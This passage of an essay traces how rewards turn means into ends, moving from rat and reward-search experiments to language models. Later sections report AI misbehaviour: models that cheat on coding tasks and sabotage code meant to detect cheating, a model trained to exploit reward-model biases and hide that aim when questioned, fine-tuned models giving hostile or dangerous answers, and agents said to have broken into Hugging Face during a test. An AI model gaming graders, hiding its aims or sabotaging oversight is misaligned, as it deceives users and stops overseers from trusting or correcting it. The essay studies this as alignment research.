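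Hubinger and colleagues' stubbed-toe example was about limited computation. Late feedback causes a separate difficulty, which more computation can't fix. Even offspring born during the animal's lifetime provide poor feedback, because a rat that eats thousands of meals and has a handful of litters can't tell from the litters which meals were good for it.

Animals can sometimes learn from consequences that come late. Garcia (1981) describes giving rats sweet water and then injecting them with a drug that made them ill. The rats came to avoid the taste, and delays of up to 30 minutes made little difference. This seems to be a special ability. In an earlier experiment, Garcia and Robert Koelling made rats ill after they had drunk flavoured water accompanied by flashes and clicks. The rats later avoided the flavour but not the flashes and clicks. Rats seem predisposed to associate illness with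 something they ate, which is usually the cause. No similar mechanism could link a meal to its effect on how many grandchildren an animal has.

### Searching for a good reward function

Selection therefore faces a design problem, which is to find rewards that an animal can learn from during its life and that lead it to leave descendants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto stated this problem mathematically. The best reward function is

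r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all reward functions r under consideration

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance. The agent never observes F. An outer search, which stands in for evolution, compares reward functions by the fitness they lead to.

One of their test environments, the hungry-thirsty world, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, but eating works only when the agent isn't thirsty. Thirst returns at random after the agent drinks. Fitness depends only on how often the agent satisfies its hunger, so drinking doesn't directly increase it.

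The researchers considered reward functions that assign a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each function, they ran a simple learning algorithm through many simulated lives and averaged the fitness. The best functions gave by far the most reward for satisfying hunger. They also gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it wasn't. Agents rewarded partly for relieving thirst ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating.

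An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn that drinking helps, but it would have to drink, reach the food before becoming thirsty again, and eat. Suppose the food is ten steps from the water and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Even an agent that walks straight to the food will get there before thirst returns only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A beginner that wanders will succeed far less often, so most of its early drinks will earn no reward. If relieving thirst also earns a small reward, the agent can start learning to drink from its first drink.

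If the reward for not being thirsty were as large as the reward for eating, an agent could stay beside the water and drink for the rest of its life. This would be the same failure as in Marklund and colleagues' example, where the agent settled in the instrumental state. The best reward functions avoided it by making the reward for not being thirsty small compared with the reward for eating.

Another of their environments resembles the 1930 maze experiment. Agents could open boxes, which in one version contained food only during the second half of each agent's life. During the first half, a reward for eating gave the agents nothing to learn from. The best reward function also rewarded them for opening boxes. This would have looked like play to an observer during the first half, but it meant the agents were already skilled at opening boxes when the food arrived.

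In 2010, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that these extra rewards compensate for an agent's limits. An agent that could always work out the best plan would need no reward other than fitness. But if an agent has a short life, a poor memory or can't plan far ahead, a different reward function can lead to higher fitness. Means can therefore become ends without any mistake by the designer, since the search measured fitness accurately and still produced a reward for drinking. The reward can also persist after it stops being useful. If an agent moved to a world where thirst no longer prevented eating, the same reward function would still lead it to seek water.

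In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of rewards without defining a fitness score. Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and those that gathered enough energy reproduced. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the rating.

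Populations with both evolution and learning tended to survive longer than populations with only one of them. In one long-lived population, selection at first preserved the genes that made agents judge plants to be good. This judgement acted as an inborn reward that taught agents to approach plants. Later, agents began to inherit the approaching behaviour itself. Because they then depended less on learning it, the inborn reward became less valuable, selection on its genes weakened, and mutations accumulated in them.

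### Innate rewards and a learned world model

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about the safety of future AI, thinks human motivation has a similar division. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he describes a cortex that learns a model of the world largely from scratch and a much older system in the hypothalamus and brainstem that supplies rewards. This system makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from it.

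Byrnes's model suggests another reason why evolution did not give us a desire to spread our genes. If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, the genome can't specify which brain cells will come to represent "grandchild" or "gene". Innate circuits can respond to a sweet taste or an injury, but they can't straightforwardly reward a learned, abstract idea. Byrnes also thinks that people can want only things they have a concept of. When a reader suggested that someone who would enjoy meeting an unfamiliar kind of cat already likes it, Byrnes replied that they would like it only once they thought of it. By the same reasoning, ancestors who had never heard of genes could not have wanted to spread them.

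He bases part of his argument for the role of innate rewards on AI. If a programmer set MuZero's reward to always be 0, he writes, it would produce random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. The MuZero argument shows that an agent of this kind needs some reward before it pursues any goal. It doesn't establish whether justice has its own innate reward or whether children learn to value it because fairness earns them approval.

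Scientists disagree about how much the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would largely agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. If they are right, innate circuits might have some ready-made concepts to reward, and the argument about grandchildren would be weaker.

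Byrnes also doubts that the brain makes a basic distinction between final and instrumental preferences. When he first owned a smartphone, the thought of taking it out was attractive only because he wanted to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, reaching for the phone became attractive in itself, and he began doing it without knowing why. He thinks the brain evaluates the thought of reaching for it the same way it evaluates a thought about something he wants for its own sake.

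One reader replied that there may be fewer possible final preferences than instrumental ones, so the brain could use a different algorithm for the final ones. The reader also asked why, if the two kinds are mixed, existing reinforcement learning agents don't show strategic behaviour. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero does. The reader considered this a weak form of strategy and wanted to see strategic behaviour in settings with several agents or goals. Neither had direct evidence about how the brain computes the two kinds of preference.

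Experiments on rats, reviewed in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give some indirect evidence. In a study reported in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them the pellets away from the lever and made them ill. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that they now disliked them. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than control rats, whose pellets had not made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls.

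The first group apparently took the new value of the pellets into account, while the second relied on a value or a response stored during training. This fits Byrnes's account of his phone. It also shows that the two stages respond differently when the outcome loses its value, even if the brain evaluates both with the same machinery. The experiment doesn't establish that pressing had become a drive rather than only a habit, because Adams did not test whether the rats would work around an obstacle to reach the lever.

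### Must a capable mind be curious?

Curiosity could explain why Tolman's unfed rats explored the maze at all, but in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a mind can learn a great deal without coming to value learning. He distinguishes the behaviour that helps a mind understand the world from the evolved drive that produces it in humans, and from the enjoyment of discovery that people value for its own sake. An AI with difficult goals would have to notice when something surprised it and investigate, but it could do so because a plan depended on the answer. Soares doesn't rule out that an AI might develop something like the human drive, but he argues that needing the behaviour doesn't imply having the drive.

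*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that has to avoid hunger needs to recognise nuts, decide when to bury them and remember where they are. If a learner can acquire all these abilities in pursuit of food, none of them needs its own reward. Singh also worked on the hungry-thirsty world, where a weaker learner gets further with a reward for drinking. The two papers are compatible because one reward may still be enough in principle for a good enough learner.

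A reader of Soares's post applied this view to curiosity, arguing that curious behaviour emerges only if the environment contains something new to discover, the agent can use what it discovers, and it lives long enough to benefit. Plants, for example, could not use such discoveries. Kittens play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten, so each generation has to learn to pounce. A new robot cat would have much less need to play, because engineers could copy a trained robot's network into it. A population of robots could even explore without any of them being curious, if each acted stubbornly on one guess about the world and the network they all share learned from their successes and failures.

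Another reader objected that, although a superintelligent planner may be able to work out when it needs information, a system first has to become one, and a reward for curiosity helps it improve before any other reward arrives. An agent that reaches its first reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, will succeed about once in a million attempts if it acts at random. Until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from.

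A common remedy is to pay the agent a bonus for novelty, such as

bonus = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent has a reason to move on. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues tested a bonus of this kind on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game with the ladder and the key. After the same amount of training, an agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and one without it had visited two.

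This is strong evidence that a novelty bonus can help a learner that rarely receives any other reward, but not that every learner needs one. A language model can learn from human writing about millions of discoveries without making them itself, and a system with a simulator can practise on easier versions of a task. Like other rewards, a novelty bonus during training doesn't guarantee that the finished system values what was rewarded. Soares is right that a mind could gather information without valuing it, but we can't infer from this which kind of mind a particular training method is likely to produce.

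A badly designed bonus can also lead an agent to pursue something that no longer helps it learn. If an agent is rewarded for every error in its predictions, it will watch a screen of random static forever, because it can never learn to predict the next image. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a better approach from 2007, in which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded an agent for reducing its errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because it can't get better at predicting it.

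### Objectives that an agent generates

People seem able to invent goals that nobody rewards. Gershman mentions a man who visited 46,495 pubs, a world record, and he suggests that an agent could choose its own goals with a *subjective function*, a rule that depends on the agent's internal state. His main proposal is that the agent should prefer goals that it expects to go better than it currently predicts. If V is the value the agent would obtain by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its present estimate of that value, the attraction of the goal is

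U = V − V̂

Suppose a child estimates the value of jumping for a high pencil at V̂ = 0.2, when with some practice V would be 0.7. The jump's attraction is the difference, 0.5. A pencil within easy reach has an attraction of 0 because V and V̂ are both 1, and an impossible goal has an attraction of 0 because both are 0. Once the child has mastered the jump and her estimate has risen to 0.7, the jump no longer attracts her and she moves on to something else.

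Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz ran a similar experiment with real pencils. When asked to fetch a pencil, most four- and five-year-olds took one they could reach easily, but when invited to play a game instead, they tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. In another task, children who had to fetch stickers from a box walked straight to it, while most of those invited to play followed a spiral path drawn on the floor. Gershman interprets this as the efficient pursuit of self-chosen goals, since a pencil that requires jumping is a good choice if the goal is to jump.

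The theory is less convincing as an explanation of why people and animals sometimes seek information and sometimes avoid it. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food only half the time to one that always gave food, provided that coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of the uncertain option, so they could expect pleasant surprises. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, and he suggests this is because they are too optimistic and so expect unpleasant surprises. Both explanations are possible, but a theory that allows for pessimism in one case and optimism in the other is hard to refute without separate measurements of what the pigeons and people expected.

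An agent that chooses its own rewards might also cheat by finding everything rewarding. Gershman argues that his rule prevents this, because the agent would soon come to expect the high rewards and U would fall to 0. The agent could instead keep its expectations low by learning slowly, so that success always surprised it. To discourage this, he suggests mixing U with ordinary value:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

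The agent cares only about value when α is 1 and only about pleasant surprises when α is 0. Slow learning reduces the value the agent obtains, so it harms the agent more when α is high. He speculates that people differ in α and that this affects how easily they deceive themselves.

It is debatable whether such an agent generates its own objectives. Gershman acknowledges that one could redescribe it as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by including its internal state in the description of the world. It would then have one fixed objective, and the goals it chooses would be means of achieving it. In his model, a child who invents the game of jumping for pencils doesn't invent the rule that makes the game attractive. He has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

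## Goblins, insecure code and a model that pleases its grader

In 2025, some of OpenAI's language models started mentioning goblins, a habit as pointless as Byrnes reaching for his phone without knowing why. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the cause was a reward for a conversational style. The models had already learned the concept of a goblin from predicting text, and later training changed when they used it. Later training can also change when models use more dangerous concepts, such as a villain or a grader with known weaknesses.

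### A reward for playfulness

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more frequent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in other responses.

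OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the Nerdy personality. When its researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", they found that the reward scored the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. This figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, or whether the reward responded to the words themselves, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. The update rule would have had much the same effect either way, because it reinforces the whole answer, including any words that contributed nothing to the score.

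The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For instance, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin doubled from 4 to 8 in 1,000, the share elsewhere might double from 5 to 10 in 100,000. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and the reward could not penalise goblins in ordinary conversations because it never applied there.

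OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

When answers that mention goblins are reused as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the word is part of the correct answer, so the loss pushes the model towards it in any style, not only the one in which it earned a reward. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. The loop would explain this increase, but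 measuring how much of it the loop caused would require training a version of the model without those examples.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins by one version of GPT-5.4 fell. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

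### Are goblins small paperclips?

As in the story of the paperclip maximiser, a narrow reward favoured something its designers hadn't intended, and the model kept producing it where the reward never applied. The goblins are persuasive evidence that the effects of a narrow reward can spread. This happened in a commercial system with a huge number of users, and it required no superintelligence or planning.

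But the paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it does whatever leads to more paperclips, and OpenAI's account contains no sign that a model did anything in order to bring up goblins. A model with a drive to mention them might turn a conversation about tax towards folklore, keep the goblins when a user asked for a shorter text, or get round the Codex instruction by describing goblins without naming them. OpenAI reports no such behaviour, though it doesn't report testing for it either. It describes a word that turns up in metaphors, most often when the conversation calls for playfulness, which is what we would expect of a habit. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that the habit involves a whole category of comic creatures, which makes it broader than a verbal tic but still not a goal the model pursues.

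### Insecure code and hostile answers

In a more worrying case of spreading, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers didn't mention it.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, though its fine-tuning data contained neither. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

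They also trained two sets of control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. Since the second set used the same code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention matters. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who gives a teacher a flawed example on request is being helpful.

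A follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), found an exception in GPT-4.1. After training on the teaching version, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4o, the original model, reached only 0.3 per cent after training on the teaching version. The control therefore still holds for GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 the legitimate purpose seems to have confined part of the effect to conversations that resemble the training data.

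### Characters learned from text

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the network (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and all of these datasets caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

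Wang and colleagues compared the models before and after fine-tuning using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They ran both models on 44 questions and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested each feature by adding its direction to the original model's activations, at a strength that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

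The strongest of these features is active on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on users' attempts to get around a model's rules by giving it a new persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satire that recommends reckless schemes.

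These results suggest that the model learned to represent many kinds of characters while learning to predict text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to write flawed code or give bad advice. Fine-tuning on such examples can therefore lower the loss by strengthening those characters, which also makes their other behaviors more likely.

Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of 99 per cent what a careful assistant would write and 1 per cent what a malicious one would write. The careful assistant gives unrequested insecure code with probability 0.01, and the malicious one with probability 0.5. If we update the shares by Bayes' rule, one example of such code raises the malicious assistant's share to 34 per cent, and two raise it to 96 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both assistants might supply it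 with probability 0.5, and the shares don't change. Gradient descent doesn't perform this calculation, but it favours whatever makes the training answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning provided further support. Training on text written by another model might pass on that model's misalignment unnoticed, because text carries a great deal of information. A reward is a single number, so there is much less room for this to happen. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers in four areas. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and some called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

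*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than half a per cent after good advice. In one of Google's Gemma models, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent without any training on bad advice. Only about a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment at all. But features chosen at random from those that had changed most did almost nothing, so the misalignment was not simply damage from altering the activations.

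The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features. They found stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. Fine-tuning on requests and answers that a language model had written from these documents reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

A villain in a story is therefore not enough to make the assistant behave badly. A text predictor needs a concept of villains for the same reason it needs a concept of dogs, and it can use that concept while the assistant it portrays remains polite. The damage may come from training examples that put the villain's words in the assistant's answers. The machine-written phrasing also differed from that of the web documents, so it could be responsible too. Vetter and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

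### Why the change is broad

In principle, a model could learn to give bad financial advice and still behave well in everything else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that behaving badly in general is much easier to learn than this kind of narrow change. Soligo and colleagues compared the two on efficiency (roughly, how much a change lowers the loss for its size) and stability (roughly, how well it withstands small disturbances).

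Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower alternative by repeatedly training one model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. No run produced a model that fitted the training data as well as the others but behaved much better elsewhere. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution that these schedules didn't reach may still exist.

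To behave badly only in financial matters, a model needs a rule for bad advice and a condition that limits the rule to finance. If all the training examples are about finance, the condition never improves the score, so there is reason to expect the model to learn the rule without it. Similarly, training never rewarded Langosco and colleagues' agent for learning when keys are useless, because its training mazes always had plenty of chests.

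If this is right, adding well-behaved examples on other subjects should teach the model the condition. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3 per cent with only a fifth of the data insecure. They also trained the model on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up a fifth of the recipes, the model behaved well if a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip.

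Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code instead, so nothing in the request indicated which kind of answer would follow. Their model became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups graded answers differently, but it suggests that a model confines bad behaviour to a particular context when the training data link the behaviour to that context.

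A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. According to the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". One of Zhang and colleagues' results gives some support to this explanation. They fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on quality. The most unpopular answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most popular ones, to a lesser extent. The effect of the popular answers is hard to explain if fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening a villainous character.

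Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, however. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Both processes may occur, with the harmful content of the examples adding to whatever damage fine-tuning does by itself.

### Failures to replicate, and quick reversals

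The effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that earlier studies had linked to emergent misalignment. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

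Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.5, because the behaviour increased by half as much as it could have. The average score across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

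Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions when averaged over the eight models. It still increased discrimination by 0.18 on their measure. The original study had found its strongest effects in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised for code, so the other models may be less susceptible to this dataset. The training was also gentler than in some other studies, with a learning rate a tenth of Vetter and colleagues'. This could have weakened the effect if misalignment grows as a model fits its data more closely.

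*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result. Its researchers fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18 per cent. Given Dubiński and colleagues' work, the other five might also be misaligned, but only in conversations that resemble the bad advice.

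Misaligned models also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions, and found that 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A mixture of several evil personas could explain these differences, but a single one couldn't.

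The misalignment was also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent. The model presumably still had the persona concept but used it less. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful conversations and still got misaligned answers about 0.4 per cent of the time when they asked for Python strings. The further training had greatly reduced the misalignment but hadn't entirely removed its connection with code.

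It is difficult to say whether these models have a drive to cause harm. Their behaviour is too general to be a habit like mentioning goblins, since the answers about bank robbery and Nazis share no words with a flawed Python program. But most of the tests grade a single answer. A model could suggest a robbery because it is playing a character, and the tests don't show whether it would work towards one over many steps or try another way when something stopped it. The results support the view that the model learned the concept of a villain because it helped with prediction, and that fine-tuning led the model to use the concept more widely. A model that consistently plays a villain while controlling a computer might also get round obstacles as a villain would, and the distinction between playing a part and having a drive would then matter less to the people affected.

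### Models that learned to cheat

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported training a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. The model had already read documents about possible cheats. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings, and in some tests it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this wider misbehavior, much as requesting insecure code for teaching purposes had.

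Others have found weaker versions of the effect. In a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. It scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was still more active. An outside replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, was also only partly successful, judging by its title.

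### Fifty-two beliefs about a grader

A model that cheats to pass a test may have no general aim of pleasing graders. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a model that seemed to have one. To create a realistic target for *auditing*, the search for hidden aims in a trained model, they deliberately gave the model this aim and tried to conceal it.

The aim was to exploit the faults of reward models. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents, written to look like ordinary text, that described 52 supposed biases. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and to answers that put the atomic number in brackets after the name of a chemical element. The researchers invented these biases, but real reward models have equally odd ones. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically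 Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spaces.

Next, Marks and colleagues trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and left out the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing when questioned.

The model also acted on the biases that this training had left out. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour, but nobody had rewarded the model for adding colours to Spanish answers. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes can't explain this, because the only link between chocolate and colour words is that the documents described both as raising reward models' scores. The model apparently combined a fact it had learned by prediction with a tendency, learned in later training, to do what reward models score highly.

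In December 2025, Anthropic published a replication using the open model Llama 3.3 70B and the same three stages. The forum post *open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that this model also acts on its aim in situations it wasn't trained on, and hides the aim from automated questioning.

Four teams audited the original model without knowing its aim. The three that could examine the model's parameters and training data identified the aim, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams searched the data for suspicious text, which led them to the documents about reward models, and used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the biases.

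A later method needs only the model's predictions. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the fine-tuned Llama model and the original on ordinary web text and recorded which next tokens the fine-tuned model favoured more than the original did. Words such as "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) were near the top of the list, and the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", the subject the biases have in common. With Spanish or multilingual text, colour words appeared too. Such a list is good evidence that a model has absorbed the documents, but a model that knew about the biases without being inclined to act on them might produce a similar one.

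The evidence for a drive is that the model still adds chocolate when no reward model is scoring it and the recipe would be better without it. The tendency also takes different forms in different situations, as a pursuit would. Alternatively, the documents may have linked Spanish answers with colours so often that the model mentions colours by association. Researchers could test this by telling the model that today's grader dislikes chocolate. If the model is trying to please graders, it should leave the chocolate out, whereas a model acting by association would probably keep it in.

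The goblin habit required none of this. A reward model happened to score answers with goblins higher, and the update rule made such answers more frequent, whether or not the language model represented a reward model. If OpenAI's reward had favoured trolls, the model would have had to write about trolls during training before the reward could reinforce them. Marks and colleagues' model, by contrast, could start exploiting a new bias after reading about it. Both models gave users something that a reward model scored highly and the users hadn't asked for, so a list of their odd answers would not distinguish the habit from the apparent drive. To do that, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its answers change.

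In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked. This finding doesn't settle whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake or as a means to completing the task, because knowledge of the scorer would have helped with either.
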